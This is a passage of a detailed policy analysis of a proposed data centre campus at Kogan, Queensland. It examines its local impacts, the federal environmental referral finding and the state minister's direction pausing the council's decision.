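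On 18 August, neighbouring Toowoomba Regional Council voted unanimously to draft a policy that would stop data centres on its supply network from using drinking water in their operations, according to w.media's *Queensland council moves to protect drinking water as data centre enquiries mount* (2026). The draft is due by February 2027. The deputy mayor, Rebecca Vonhoff, said the council was preparing for potential development, not reacting to a particular application. A similar policy in the Western Downs would have little effect at Kogan, where Zerra does not plan to rely on town water.

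### Housing and services

The construction village is Zerra's main response to concerns about housing. It could house all 1,500 direct construction workers, so they should not have to compete for rental homes in Dalby. They would still use some local services, and if they all came from elsewhere, they would add about 4% to the council area's population.

The village does not solve the problem of housing permanent staff. If all 1,400 workers in the developer's forecast moved to the district with households averaging 2.5 people, the population would grow by 3,500, or 10%. The newcomers would need homes, schools, doctors and the extra household water that Balmain mentioned. The real increase would be smaller, because local people would take some of the jobs and other workers would commute.

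The housing and jobs forecasts also depend on each other. The traffic study implies far fewer daily workers. If it is more accurate, there would be less pressure on housing but also fewer new jobs based in the district. The council needs one workforce forecast to assess both.

### Farmland

The application covers 725.5 hectares, about 0.02% of the council's area. Craze overstates the size several times over when he or she writes that "thousands of hectares of grazing land" would switch from grain production to data processing. The property is also a feedlot, where cattle eat grain and other feed in pens. The council's planning scheme already sets the area aside for major industry.

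The direct loss of farmland is therefore a fairly weak objection, but the feedlot's closure could still affect other farms. Whiteman reported 16,000 cattle there in October, and growers who supply its feed would lose a customer unless the business moved somewhere nearby. Farmers also share water and power networks with the campus, and Balmain's September objections were about those rather than the land.

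### Noise and roads

Zerra's solution to the water problem could make noise worse. The outdoor fans and chillers would run day and night, and their sound can carry a long way in quiet countryside. The back-up generators would add noise during tests and power cuts.

Distance should help with noise, since the industrial area is meant to keep heavy industry well away from homes. The Lane Cove site is closer to residents, and one objector on the NSW Planning Portal complained of "constant noise" so near homes, a school and a park. The council could also limit the noise reaching the nearest houses, which would be easier to enforce than a general promise to be a good neighbour.

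Traffic would be heaviest during construction, with a forecast peak of 230 heavy-vehicle movements a day, or about one truck every two and a half minutes over a ten-hour day. Zerra might bring some materials to Dalby by rail, but trucks would still have to carry them to the site. Road damage is probably the easiest of the main concerns to fix with money, because the council can inspect the roads beforehand and require the developer to pay for repairs, but residents would still have to live with the traffic.

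### The lack of specific rules

Prenzler's complaint that no government had specific legislation for the project's impacts is also the best argument for a pause. If the council had decided in November, it would have had no state or federal data centre standards to consider. It might be able to consider some in a later decision, because it can give weight to rules that change while it is assessing an application.

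Business groups agree that the rules are unclear but want a different solution. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, called for a "clear and nationally consistent regulatory environment" in a submission to the federal inquiry into AI standards. It wanted councils and states to keep assessing data centres through their existing processes, with a single "front door" to coordinate approvals, according to AAP's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026). It opposed adding a separate federal process. These proposals could save developers time, but coordinating approvals would not give the council at Dalby a standard for judging the campus's effect on the grid.

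### The case for jobs and investment

If about half of the district's 35,000 residents work, the 1,000 to 1,400 permanent jobs in the forecasts would equal 6–8% of the present workforce. In their joint statement, Zerra and Anthropic promised "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home", according to The Queenslander. Young people who would otherwise leave for Brisbane could benefit if the developer and its tenant trained and hired them, but the forecasts do not guarantee local hiring.

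In September the mayor told The Queenslander that the permanent jobs would be "massive, for our region", but stressed that the project still needed approval. On 1 December he backed the state's pause and said the community deserved confidence "that the right questions have been asked" before a decision.

This was a clear change of emphasis, but he had not turned against the project. He did not say in either report how the council should decide, and publicly taking a side could have led to a claim that its decision was biased. The submissions may have changed his view, or he may have accepted an order that the council had to follow. Backing the pause also meant he did not have to defend an approval or a refusal before Christmas.

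The Business Council described data centres as "becoming as essential to Australia's economy as roads, ports and the electricity grid" and warned that uncertain rules would send investment elsewhere, leaving Australia with lower productivity and weaker AI capabilities. There is some evidence that developers do withdraw. GreenSquareDC scrapped a A$1.1 billion project in Western Australia in May and blamed the state's "highly conservative" planning laws, according to Business News' *Plug pulled on $1.1b GreensquareDC data centre* (2026). However, a developer has reason to blame the rules when its project fails, and the company had faced more than 1,800 objections at Hazelmere.

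Shares in the data centre operator NEXTDC fell more than 40% in October after community opposition led the network company Jemena to pause work on power lines for NEXTDC's M3 data centre in Melbourne. The fall supports part of the Business Council's argument, because investors clearly regard local resistance as a serious financial risk. But the dispute is hard to reconcile with the council's claim that developers "already engage" communities early enough to inform planning. The Kogan site has an advantage because it is close to a major substation and may need few new lines nearby.

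Even if the Business Council is right about the national economy, the benefits might not reach people near the campus. The independent senator David Pocock argued that host communities were not being offered enough and proposed a 5% levy on data centres, which the Parliamentary Budget Office estimated would raise A$500 million by 2030. The levy could address part of the complaint at Kogan, but only if the federal government spent some of the money in places like Dalby. David Shoebridge, the Greens leader, claimed that data centres would drive up unemployment, inflation and interest rates. Higher power prices could add to inflation, but AAP's report gives no evidence for the claim about unemployment, and construction would create jobs at least for a time.

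### Three other contested projects

Opposition was also growing outside Queensland. AAP's *Community demands moratorium on data centre approvals* (2026) reported that activists from across New South Wales rallied in Sydney on 5 December for a nationwide pause on new approvals. Disputes over three other projects in 2026 had developed differently.

Goodman scrapped a planned A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney in September after a public backlash, according to Reuters, which does not name the suburb. It may have been Goodman's proposal in Lane Cove. In the Cove's *Goodman Data Centre Under Pressure After Mass Public Submissions* (2026) reported in May that this proposal had drawn more submissions than any other project on New South Wales's list of 41 data centre applications and modifications. The next highest had almost 190. Lane Cove already had several data centres, and the first in its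 western business park had drawn only 20 submissions, so opposition may have grown as more were built. Bronwyn Cumbo, who researches the industry at the University of Technology Sydney, told the North Shore Lorikeet that the pushback might continue as long as communities felt ignored.

People in the Southern Highlands, a rural district south-west of Sydney, have been arguing over a proposed data centre at Moss Vale. *Berry wins praise for Data Centre stance* (Carless, 2026) reports that in July the local federal MP, Carol Berry, said she shared residents' concerns and questioned whether the project fitted the federal government's priorities. Her support helped the opponents politically, but federal MPs do not decide state planning applications. By November, *An Australian first* (Heilbuth, 2026) described a community that had set new terms for data centre development. Heilbuth regards Australia's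 need for data centres as largely settled, but their location and terms as "far less settled". The dispute was therefore partly about the conditions for building, and no final approval or refusal appears to have ended it.

The developer of the Northern Territory project withdrew its timetable because the regulator needed more time to set environmental parameters, according to iTnews' *NT data centre pulls timeline after regulator stalls* (2026). The project may be the A$40 billion gas-powered data centre that Beetaloo Energy proposes near Darwin, although that is unconfirmed. 350 Australia's *Protect Our Water*, a petition against the Beetaloo proposal, puts its electricity use at more than six times the current peak demand of Darwin and Katherine. The territory's government has courted data centres, so the delay shows that projects with political support still need environmental assessment.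 Kogan resembles this case more than Goodman's, because its developer still wants to build and is waiting for government.

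## The federal environmental decision of 25 November 2026

Some of the people who asked the council to wait wanted the project to clear environmental hurdles first. It cleared the federal one on 25 November, when the National Environmental Protection Agency (National EPA) found that the campus was not a "controlled action", meaning it needs no full federal assessment. The agency decided only whether that assessment was needed, though some news outlets reported the decision as environmental approval. Most of the residents' concerns had no bearing on the decision.

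### What the federal test covers

The test comes from the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act), Australia's main national environmental law. According to the Queensland Law Handbook, developers must refer a project to the federal government if it is likely to significantly affect a "matter of national environmental significance". Carrying out a controlled action without approval is an offence.

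These matters form a fixed list. A government flow chart, the Department of Agriculture's *EPBC Act environment assessment process*, and a guide from the Environmental Defenders Office, EDO's *EPBC Act Referrals and Opportunities to Comment* (2023), cover it between them:

- world heritage properties and national heritage places;
- wetlands of international importance;
- threatened species and ecological communities;
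- migratory species;
- the marine environment, including the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park;
- nuclear actions;
- water resources, but only where coal seam gas or large coal mining affects them.

Threatened species and ecological communities are the most likely to matter on a cattle property 250 km inland. The remaining brigalow woodland of inland Queensland, for example, is a listed community. Under federal guidelines, an impact is significant if it is important or notable in its context, and likely if there is a real chance it will happen, even if that chance is below 50%.

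The size of a project therefore matters less than where it is and what lives there. A small quarry in rare woodland could need a full assessment, while a data centre costing A$14.5 billion on bare ground might not.

### The referral and the finding

The federal process for the campus, under referral number 2026/10667, started on 28 September and ended 58 days later, according to Sean. The National EPA had begun work only on 1 July. Under its guidance, the environment minister or a delegate makes these decisions, so the agency's officials presumably acted as the minister's delegates.

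The public has 10 business days to comment on a referral, according to the EPBC Public Portal's *All referrals* page. If the comment period for Kogan opened on 28 September, it closed in mid-October, about four weeks before the council stopped taking submissions. People who wrote only to the council did not take part in the federal process, which invites comments solely on whether the project is a controlled action.

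Despite that limit, people still use referrals to object on other grounds. In *EPBC fields tsunami of submissions on renewables-backed data centre*, Williamson (2026) reported in November that another data centre proposal had drawn 481 submissions under the same Act after a campaign against the project's gas plans. The project would also have solar, wind and batteries.

The agency took 58 days, or about 41 business days, to decide the Kogan referral, roughly twice the limit of 20 business days. Howland reported this as "just two months", which makes the decision sound hurried. The Act pauses the time limit while the government waits for more information from a developer, which could explain the extra time. The same finding took only about a month for the Wooderson Solar Farm, a A$1.9 billion solar and battery project at Gladstone in Queensland, according to Renew Economy.

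Two months looks short beside a full assessment. The federal environment department's *Approval decision brief* (DCCEEW, 2026) recommended approval of a gas project in Queensland's Surat and Bowen Basins and set 17 March 2026 as the deadline for the decision. That project's referral number dates from 2020. Gas projects raise harder questions about groundwater than data centres do, so the Kogan campus might not have taken six years, but a full assessment would almost certainly have ruled out opening in 2027.

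Howland quotes the agency's conclusion that the project was "unlikely to have a significant impact on matters of national environmental significance" but gives no reasons for it. Readers cannot judge from the conclusion alone whether the agency applied the test well, because it does not show which species or habitats officials considered, how much native vegetation is on the property, or whether anyone surveyed it in the right season.

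### Why "approval" is the wrong word

Howland wrote that the federal government had "granted environmental approval", and MacroBusiness that the project had "received environmental approval". Under the EPBC Act, approval comes at the end of a process that the campus never entered. The National EPA describes four findings that can follow a referral:

| Finding | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Clearly unacceptable | The project cannot go ahead in that form |
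| Controlled action | The agency assesses the project in full, and the minister or a delegate then decides whether to approve it |
| Not a controlled action, if done in a particular manner | The developer may proceed without further assessment but must follow the manner set out in the decision |
| Not a controlled action | The developer may proceed as described in the referral, without further assessment |

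Sean gives the outcome for Kogan simply as "not a controlled action", which suggests that the last row applies. If so, the federal decision did not impose a particular way of building or running the campus, and would not, for instance, hold Zerra to air cooling as a council condition could.

The finding is also common. The National EPA says the government has received more than 6,000 referrals since the Act began, and that more than 1,000 of them, roughly one in six, were controlled actions.

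For Zerra, the decision is in practice close to an approval and in some ways better. The company avoids a long assessment and the conditions that could have followed. It also gains legal protection, because the government cannot prosecute a developer under the Act for carrying out a project it found was not a controlled action, even if the work harms a protected species. This gives developers a reason to refer projects they believe are harmless.

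Federal officials decided only that the campus was unlikely to cause significant harm to the listed matters. Calling this decision an "approval" is misleading, mainly because a reader could reasonably think the officials had studied the campus's effects on power, water and the climate and found them acceptable.

The protection also has limits, because the developer must carry out the project as its referral describes. Zerra referred four buildings, so the two extra buildings in the HDR engineering report would probably need another referral or new legal advice. So would the on-site gas power station that Zerra has not ruled out. The minister can refuse to accept a referral that appears to be part of a larger project, which discourages developers from dividing a project into pieces that each look harmless. Opponents could ask why Zerra referred four buildings if it already had firm plans for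 six, but the published documents do not show that it had such plans.

The federal finding does not bind the council either. A project can have no significant effect on a nationally threatened species and still be too noisy for its neighbours or put too much strain on the local roads.

### Whether emissions count

Gibson explains in *EPBC Act reforms*, a briefing on the federal parliament's website, that the climate effects of an individual project do not trigger referral or assessment under the EPBC Act. The campus could therefore become one of the country's larger sources of demand for coal and gas power without affecting the federal decision.

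Environmental groups have tried to bring emissions under the Act indirectly, on the grounds that greenhouse gases warm the climate, which destroys the habitat of species the Act protects. Gibson notes that the government already lists habitat loss from climate change as a key threat to wildlife. The *Statement of Reasons Mount Pleasant* (2023) records a request of this kind about a coal mine in New South Wales. Environmental Justice Australia, a legal group, argued that there was substantial new information about the mine's effects on protected matters, including some missing from the original referral decision. The minister left that decision in place. The argument would be harder to make for a data centre, since most of its emissions come from other companies' power stations and depend on what those stations burn in future.

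Parliament passed major reforms to the Act in late 2025. They created the National EPA and provided for new national environmental standards, but did not change this by adding a "climate trigger", as *Federal environmental reform*, a note by the law firm Allens, confirms. Instead, some developers must estimate their direct emissions (scope 1) and those from the electricity they buy (scope 2) if they exceed a threshold, and explain how they will manage them. Environmental Justice Australia's *What's in Australia's new environment laws* points out that developers do not have to reduce their emissions.

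Scope 2 matters most for a data centre because it covers the power stations that supply the computers. An official disclosure for Kogan would have given the public a figure from the developer to compare with the Climate Council's estimate. But according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 29, 2025-26*, the requirement applies at the assessment stage, which a project reaches only after the government finds that it is a controlled action. The Kogan finding therefore also meant that the disclosure rule did not apply to the project.

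Even the opposite finding might not have led to a disclosure in time. The disclosure requirement had not started when Gibson wrote, and she expected the detailed regulations in late 2026 or early 2027. She also thought it would apply to only a small proportion of controlled actions.

The government usually answers that other laws deal with emissions, and the independent review behind the reforms advised against duplicating those laws in the EPBC Act. The main such law is the Safeguard Mechanism, which sets a declining limit for facilities that directly emit more than 100,000 tonnes a year. This answer is weak for a data centre that runs on grid power. By a rough calculation, Zerra's diesel generators would have to power the whole campus for three or four days a year to emit that much. An on-site gas power station would easily exceed the threshold. Under a separate scheme, the campus would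 probably have to report its emissions and energy use each year, but only once it was operating. Gibson notes that neither scheme involves assessing or approving a facility's effect on the climate.

### Electricity prices and water

Electricity prices are not on the federal list. A full assessment would not have considered them as a separate ground, because it examines only the impacts the government identified when it found the project to be a controlled action. If officials had required an assessment because of a threatened bird, for example, it would have examined the project's effects on that bird. People worried about their power bills had little to gain from the referral except delay.

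The Act protects water resources as such only through its "water trigger", which applied to coal seam gas and large coal mines before the reforms. The deal between the government and the Greens extended the trigger to all types of gas projects, according to Resources Review's *Gas projects face new federal scrutiny*. It still does not cover data centres, so a gas company drilling near Dalby could face a federal assessment of its effect on groundwater, while a data centre next door using the same amount of water would not.

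The campus's water use could still have mattered if it threatened something else on the list, for example by drying out an internationally important wetland or a threatened frog's habitat. That seems unlikely at the planned 66 kilolitres a day. The more relevant risk is the much larger supply needed for construction and for filling the cooling loops, since Zerra could take that water from off the site.

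### The case for a quick decision on a feedlot

Kogan looks like a fairly easy site for the question the agency had to answer. Cattle feedlots damage native plants because thousands of animals stand in pens on bare or compacted ground and trucks deliver feed every day. Replacing the pens with buildings would destroy little further habitat. The council has set the area aside for heavy industry. The substation is 600 metres away, so Zerra should not need to clear a long corridor for new power lines.

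The government has reached the same finding for other energy-related projects nearby. DCCEEW's *Notification of referral decision* for the Tuckeroo Battery records it for a 500 MW battery at Hopeland, also in the Western Downs. The Wooderson project includes 450 MW of solar panels, which at a typical two hectares per megawatt would cover about 900 hectares, more than the whole Kogan property. Since a project that large cleared the test in a month, it is not suspicious that four buildings on a feedlot cleared it in two.

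The argument depends on where construction would take place. Feedlot pens rarely fill a property of more than 700 hectares, so the rest could include trees, creek banks or regrowth that a threatened species uses. The buildings would take up a small part of the land, but the project also needs roads, substations, a concrete plant and a village for 1,500 workers. Comparing a map of the works with a vegetation survey would resolve most of the question of whether they overlap with habitat.

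Matching the campus's yearly electricity use with solar power would take 7.8 GW of panels, covering roughly 15,600 hectares, more than 20 times the area of the Kogan property. Because the federal test is based on habitat, some of these solar farms could need full federal assessment for the land they cover, even though the data centre did not.

### Greenpeace's call for a moratorium

Greenpeace Australia Pacific called for an urgent moratorium on approving and building AI data centres. Its spokesperson Joe Rafalowicz wanted the moratorium to last until there were national laws to manage the growth of data centres. He told Howland it was "frankly absurd" that the government had waved the project through. He said the federal government had given Queensland a "free pass" to power data centres with coal and gas, which would raise other customers' bills and worsen floods and extreme heat.

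Rafalowicz's criticism is much stronger against the law than against the agency. The National EPA could not lawfully have found the campus to be a controlled action on the basis of its power use, however large. But he is right that the finding exposed a gap. Analysts had warned in September, as Hannam reported, that the project could add significantly to emissions unless it brought its own renewable power. The federal environmental test provided no way to act on that warning.

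A moratorium would give governments time to fill the gap before developers secured more sites and grid connections. If parliament passed the planned federal law in early 2027, the wait might be only a few months, though legislation is often delayed. The main drawback is that a general ban would also stop data centres that paid for new wind farms and batteries, and a construction ban would affect projects that already had permission and finance. Requiring new clean supply as a condition of each approval would be more precise, but would first require the legal power to do so.

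The National EPA decides referrals one at a time and could not have declared a moratorium through this process. A moratorium would take new federal legislation or action by the states. Queensland has since intervened, but its order froze only this project (Stafford, 2026, *State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash*).

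## The ministerial direction of 27 November 2026

On Friday 27 November, two days after the federal decision, Bleijie directed Western Downs Regional Council not to decide the application for 60 business days. He published the direction in an extraordinary edition of the Queensland Government Gazette, number 72. Submissions had closed 12 business days earlier.

### The order and the law behind it

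According to The Queenslander, Bleijie wrote that the pause would allow further assessment of the project's economic and environmental impact against the "state interest". He called the campus "a complex and significant project" because of its potential social, economic and environmental impacts, including on electricity supply and water security. The article mentions no limit on power or water use that Zerra would have to meet before the pause could end.

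The electricity reason is easy to defend for a project of this size. The finished campus would use little water, so the water reason is stronger when applied to construction and to filling the cooling loops, which still have no identified source of water.

Bleijie almost certainly used section 95(1)(b) of the Planning Act, which lets the minister order a decision-maker not to decide a current application for a stated period. News reports do not name the section, but he used it in January 2025 to stop decisions on three wind farms (Queensland Government, *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016*, 2025).

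The Act puts few limits on such an order. Under the version published by the Queensland Government (2022), the minister can act only if the matter involves, or is likely to involve, a state interest. He must name that interest and give reasons, but he does not have to consult anyone or consider material that people send him. The council must comply. If it does not, the minister can take that into account when using his other powers over the application.

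The state interest test is also easy to pass. *An alternative way to challenge development*, a 2019 fact sheet from the legal centre EDO NQ, explains that a state interest is one the minister *considers* affects an economic or environmental interest of the state or part of it. The minister can also rely on the interest in achieving the Act's purpose. Because the definition depends on the minister's own view, the council would have had little chance of defeating the order by arguing that the campus was purely a local matter.

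It is less clear how much work the council can do during the pause. Le Monde Informatique's *Australie : le projet de centre de données d'Anthropic suspendu* (2026) reported that the state had asked the council to suspend its examination of the application. In the wind farm notice, Bleijie wrote that his direction suspended both the assessment and the decision. At Kogan, however, he said the government would continue to work with the council on the assessment. The council can presumably still gather information and talk to the state and the developer, as long as it does not decide the application.

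### A direction is not a call-in

The council is still the assessment manager, although some reports suggest that the state has taken over the application. The council will decide the application after the pause unless the minister intervenes again. Howland reported that the state was considering a call-in, which would make Bleijie the decision-maker.

| | Direction not to decide | Call-in |
|---|---|---|
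| Who decides the application | The council, after the pause | The minister |
| Must the minister invite comments first? | No | Yes |
| Can submitters appeal on the merits against an approval? | Yes | No |
| Position at Kogan in early December 2026 | In force | Under consideration |

The difference between the pause and a call-in matters most to the hundreds of people who made submissions, because a call-in would remove any appeal rights they have, while the pause leaves those rights in place.

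### When the pause ends

Sixty calendar days from 27 November would end on 26 January 2027, but 60 business days take at least a month longer.

If the count starts on the next business day, Monday 30 November, and excludes only weekends and public holidays, the sixtieth business day is Thursday 25 February 2027. The weekday public holidays in that period are Christmas Day, the Boxing Day holiday on Monday 28 December, New Year's Day and Australia Day.

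If the Act's definition of a business day also excludes a Christmas shutdown from 20 December to 5 January, another nine days would not count and the period would end on Wednesday 10 March. The council therefore cannot decide before 26 February, and may have to wait until 11 March.

The council does not have to decide on the first day it can. When Bleijie lifted the pause on one of the wind farms, Bungaban, he noted that this restarted "the balance of the process". The state's planning chief executive, who was deciding that application, had 12 business days left. If the council's time limit works the same way, the council will get back whatever time it had left on 27 November, and a decision could come well into March or April.

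The direction will probably push the decision into 2027, as reported, but Bleijie could lift the pause early if Zerra satisfied the state. He ordered a four-month halt for Bungaban and lifted it after 48 days.

In the January 2025 notice, Bleijie wrote that he could call in the wind farms or give a further direction within the four months, but could not call them in afterwards. If the same rule applies at Kogan, he has until the pause ends in late February or early March to call in the data centre. Letting the pause run out would leave the decision with the council.

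### How a call-in would work

According to EDO NQ, the minister can call in an application at any stage of a council's assessment or after the council has decided. The process has five steps.

1. **Notice of a proposed call-in.** The minister notifies the council, the applicant, the referral agencies and any submitters he knows of. He gives his reasons and the point at which he proposes to restart the assessment. If the council has not yet decided, its process stops.
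2. **Representations.** People who receive the notice can argue for or against the call-in. They must have at least five days to do so.
3. **The call-in notice.** If the minister goes ahead, he must give this notice within 20 business days after the representation period ends. If he decides against it, the council's process resumes from where it stopped.
4. **A new assessment.** The minister becomes the assessment manager. Any earlier council decision loses its effect, and any appeals against it end. He can assess the project against the state interest or on its planning merits, and can direct the council to do some or all of the assessment.
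5. **The decision.** The minister approves the project, with or without conditions, or refuses it. Nobody can appeal to the Planning and Environment Court.

The second step offers less than the submissions stage did, because people are commenting mainly on who should decide the application, although they can also repeat their objections. If Bleijie restarted the assessment after the public notice stage, he might not have to invite another round of submissions on the project itself.

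Bleijie's call-in of a 150-site tourist park at Coochin Creek, on Queensland's Sunshine Coast, gives an idea of how long this takes. He proposed it on 22 April 2025 and invited representations until 23 May. Sunshine Coast News reported that his call-in notice was dated 11 June, so it took 50 days just to settle who would decide. If Bleijie had to finish those steps before the pause ended and they took as long at Kogan, he would need to start by 6 January on the shorter count or 19 January on the longer one. He could start later if he gave people less time to respond.

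A called-in project can also change substantially before approval. EDO NQ describes a nine-storey building proposed at Bargara, near a sea turtle nesting area. An earlier minister called it in and approved two buildings of no more than six storeys, with no shops and design features to limit the light reaching the turtles. At Kogan, a minister could approve one building and require evidence of new power supply before the others went ahead, if the law allowed such a condition.

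Without merits appeals, residents could not ask the court to overturn an approval, and Zerra could not ask it to overturn a refusal or remove a condition. Both would probably have only judicial review.

This could benefit Zerra, whose tenant wants to move in during 2027, because an approval from Bleijie would remove the risk of a long appeal by submitters. But a refusal from him would be much harder to reverse than one from the council.

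### Bleijie's earlier interventions

Renew Economy's summary of Stafford calls Bleijie the state's "call-in czar". The closest precedent for the Kogan order, however, is not a call-in. On 16 January 2025 he paused decisions on three large wind farms for four months:

| Wind farm | Turbines | Native vegetation to clear | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bungaban | 204 | 6.7 ha | On 5 March, Bleijie ordered a decision |
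| Wongalee | 175 | 2,172 ha | On 4 April, he ordered a decision |
| Theodore | 170 | 1,932 ha | No further direction by mid-April |

Bungaban is partly in the Western Downs, so Bleijie had already used this power on a large energy project in the same council area. He explained why he changed course in a second notice, also titled *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (2025). He was satisfied that the developer had consulted widely and could provide enough information about housing construction workers and removing the turbines at the end of their life. He gave similar reasons for Wongalee, according to the Queensland Government's *Directions under section 95 of the Planning Act 2016* (2025). The Queensland Government's *Report to the Legislative Assembly* records that Bungaban then won approval with conditions.

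That is mildly encouraging for Zerra, because an earlier pause under this power ended in approval. It also suggests that the company might use the time to provide more detail on power contracts, the source of construction water and the permanent workforce, all of which the published reports leave unclear.

In January 2025 Bleijie described each wind farm as complex and significant in relation to its potential social, economic and environmental impacts. He described the data centre in almost exactly the same way. The phrase is evidently standard, so it tells us little about his concerns at Kogan. The references to electricity supply and water security are more informative because they fit this particular project.

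The wind farm cases differ from the one at Kogan. The wind farms were going through code assessment, without public notice, and Bleijie gave that as one of his reasons for halting them. At Kogan the public had already had its say, so the pause cannot have been meant to make up for a missing consultation. The wind farm orders also concerned land clearing on a scale that is very unlikely on a cattle feedlot.

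The third difference is that at Kogan Bleijie stopped an elected council from deciding. The state's own planning chief executive was deciding the wind farm applications, so in that case he was in effect instructing his own department. The Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices*, a register last updated in April 2025, lists several earlier directions to councils, mostly about changes to their planning schemes. None of those entries, which go back to 2019, is an order not to decide a particular application. The Kogan direction may therefore be the first of its kind in at least seven years, though that version of the register would not show any issued after April 2025.

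Bleijie has also used the stronger power on wind farms. On 8 April 2025 he called in Moonlight Range, a project of up to 88 turbines, according to the Queensland Government's *Decision notice*, and he refused it the following month. He later used the Queensland Government's *Call in notice for a development application under the Planning Act 2016* to call in the Marmadua wind farm at Kumbarilla, near Dalby, which had also been in code assessment.

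Mackay and Whitsunday Life (2026) reported that, besides wind farms and the Coochin Creek tourist park, he proposed to call in two large batteries, at Bouldercombe and Pleystowe, and took submissions until 5 February 2026. These cases make a call-in at Kogan a realistic possibility, but they do not show how he would decide. The government had been promoting the data centre only ten weeks before the pause.

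### Why everyone welcomed the pause

The mayor, the campaigners and the companies all welcomed the direction, though they want different outcomes. The mayor, Andrew Smith, wanted potential impacts to be "properly understood" and appropriate solutions proposed before anyone decided. Angela Prenzler of Western Downs Says Pause called on the state government to listen to local people.

The Queenslander reported that Zerra and Anthropic welcomed the decision in their joint statement. Constantin reported only that the companies were confident of continuing to work with the state, which is more guarded. They also called the campus "a complex and significant project", repeating Bleijie's description of it.

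All of them could support the order because it doesn't decide whether the project goes ahead. A pause is close to what the campaigners asked for, as their group's name suggests. It holds the project back while governments write rules, and the project could still be refused. The mayor gets more time, and the state's help with questions that a regional council is poorly equipped to answer, such as the effect on power prices.

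Without the pause, the council might have refused the project or attached expensive conditions, given the many critical submissions. For the companies, a few months' delay is better than a refusal followed by a long appeal. They also had little to gain from criticising Bleijie, who may end up deciding the application himself. Their welcome of the pause is therefore weak evidence that they were happy with the delay, which makes opening in 2027 much harder.

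This agreement may not last. If Bleijie called in the application and approved it, the campaigners would have lost and could not appeal. If Bleijie left it with the council, the mayor would be back in the position he had just escaped. Tougher rules on power or community support could please the campaigners but raise Zerra's costs.

A long pause carries another risk for the developer, because the application stays undecided while the state prepares new rules. When Queensland moved battery approvals from councils to the state, some applications still undecided on 12 December 2025 lost their status as properly made, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Queensland government says it, not councils, will decide on battery storage projects*. Their developers could no longer rely on them. Nothing published so far indicates that the state plans to treat the Kogan application this way, but an approval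 in November would have removed the risk.

### Did public opposition cause it?

Several news outlets linked the order to local opposition. A caption in The Queenslander attributed the review to "community concern", and Renew Economy's headline mentioned a "community backlash". Le Monde Informatique listed opposition as one cause, alongside the campus's power and water needs and the lack of suitable rules.

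The change in the government's position supports this view. In August, Crisafulli was seeking more data centre investment while resisting federal renewable energy requirements, according to The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026). In September he announced Anthropic's agreement in parliament, and The Queenslander described both the state and the council as wanting to press ahead, but by the end of November Crisafulli's deputy had halted the decision.

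The number of critics had grown in that time, while the facts about power and water had hardly changed. Zerra's application already described a 1.44 GW campus in August, a month before the premier promoted the project. If the campus's demand for electricity were enough on its own to require a pause, Bleijie could have ordered one before the public made submissions. EconoTimes reported the submission count on 20 November, a week before the order.

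Timing is another possible explanation. The close of submissions and the federal finding had just removed two obstacles to a council decision, and a direction not to decide is useful only before the council decides. A government that wanted to finish its data centre rules first therefore had good reason to act then, even if few people had objected. Constantin says the pause gives the state time to complete those rules.

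The reported reasons do not mention public opposition, but this is not strong evidence that it had no influence. Bleijie had to base the order on a state interest, and a project does not affect one merely because it is unpopular. He would probably have cited electricity and water whatever his political motives. Objectors had also raised both subjects, so the official reasons overlap with the public's complaints.

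His statement about the pause comes closer to acknowledging local feeling. He said he wanted the investment and jobs from data centres while "making sure they're not in people's backyards". The word "backyards" doesn't fit the site, a feedlot in an area set aside for heavy industry, but the phrase is plainly aimed at voters who worry about having a data centre nearby.

Most likely, the unfinished rules gave the government a reason to pause, and the opposition made pausing politically easier and perhaps more urgent. There is not enough evidence to treat the petition or the submissions as the sole cause, and no public sign that the government had planned a pause before the objections arrived.

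Better evidence may come from the report that section 97 of the Planning Act requires the minister to table in parliament within 14 sitting days of a direction. It must explain the nature of the direction and the matters he considered. For the wind farms, Bleijie listed a briefing note, a preliminary assessment by officials and a human rights assessment. A similar report on Kogan could show whether officials advised him about the submissions. It may come too late to affect the decision, because 14 sitting days can take months. His report on the Bungaban direction of March 2025 came in May.

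## The state's planned rules and the decisions possible in 2027

Queensland is using the pause to finish its own planning rules for data centres. These rules could change who decides the Kogan application and what Zerra must do before it can be approved.

### What the state has announced

The framework will cover data centres' effects on electricity, water and local communities, according to Constantin, who cites Reuters. Related rules would move approval powers from regional councils to the state and require developers to show community support. The article gives no start date, size threshold or draft wording. If the government wants its rules in place before the pause ends and the council can decide, it needs them by late February or early March 2027.

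Bleijie's statement about the pause is the closest thing to an official list of aims. According to The Queenslander, he said the state wants to keep data centres out of "people's backyards", help lower power prices, and protect its "water and data sovereignty". None of these aims is yet specific enough to test a project against. The first needs a minimum distance from homes, and the second needs a method for measuring a project's effect on prices. Data sovereignty usually means keeping data under a country's own laws and control. Planning law can't easily secure that, because it regulates land use, not where a tenant sends its customers' data.

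In August, The New Daily reported that the national agreement Albanese was seeking would block data centres near homes, schools or prime agricultural land. Queensland's announced framework does not include those limits. The Kogan site would probably satisfy a rule about homes and schools because it is in an area set aside for heavy industry. Whether a cattle feedlot counts as prime agricultural land would depend on the definition.

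Queensland and the federal government agree more closely on community support. After the August national cabinet meeting, Albanese said all jurisdictions agreed that data centres need a "social licence", according to The Urban Developer. The term means public acceptance, and a planning rule would have to define how a developer can prove it, as Queensland's rules already do for wind and solar farms.

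### The wind and solar model

Queensland introduced a community benefit system on 18 July 2025, according to the Queensland Government's *Renewable energy* guide. It covers all wind farms and any solar farm of 1 MW or more. In December 2025 the government added batteries of 50 MW or more.

A developer must complete two steps before it can lodge an application:

1. **A social impact assessment.** This is a study of how the project would affect people nearby, for example by bringing in workers who need housing.
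2. **A community benefit agreement.** This is a contract with at least the local council, in which the developer promises money or other benefits.

If the two sides cannot agree after taking all reasonable steps, they can ask the head of the state planning department for mediation, according to the Queensland Government's *Community benefit* guide. In exceptional circumstances, a developer can ask the same official to waive either requirement, for instance if the study found only minor social impacts. The Queensland Government's *Social licence toolkit* tells councils to keep their requests "reasonable and proportional to the development" and not to use the money to replace existing public funding.

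The state then decides the application. For batteries, the State Assessment and Referral Agency took over from councils, but every project that needs approval goes through impact assessment, so the public can still make submissions and appeal. The Queensland Government's *Battery storage facilities* guide also sets wider notice requirements for the larger projects, whose developers must notify the owners of all land within 1,500 metres and put up a notice in each township in the affected council areas.

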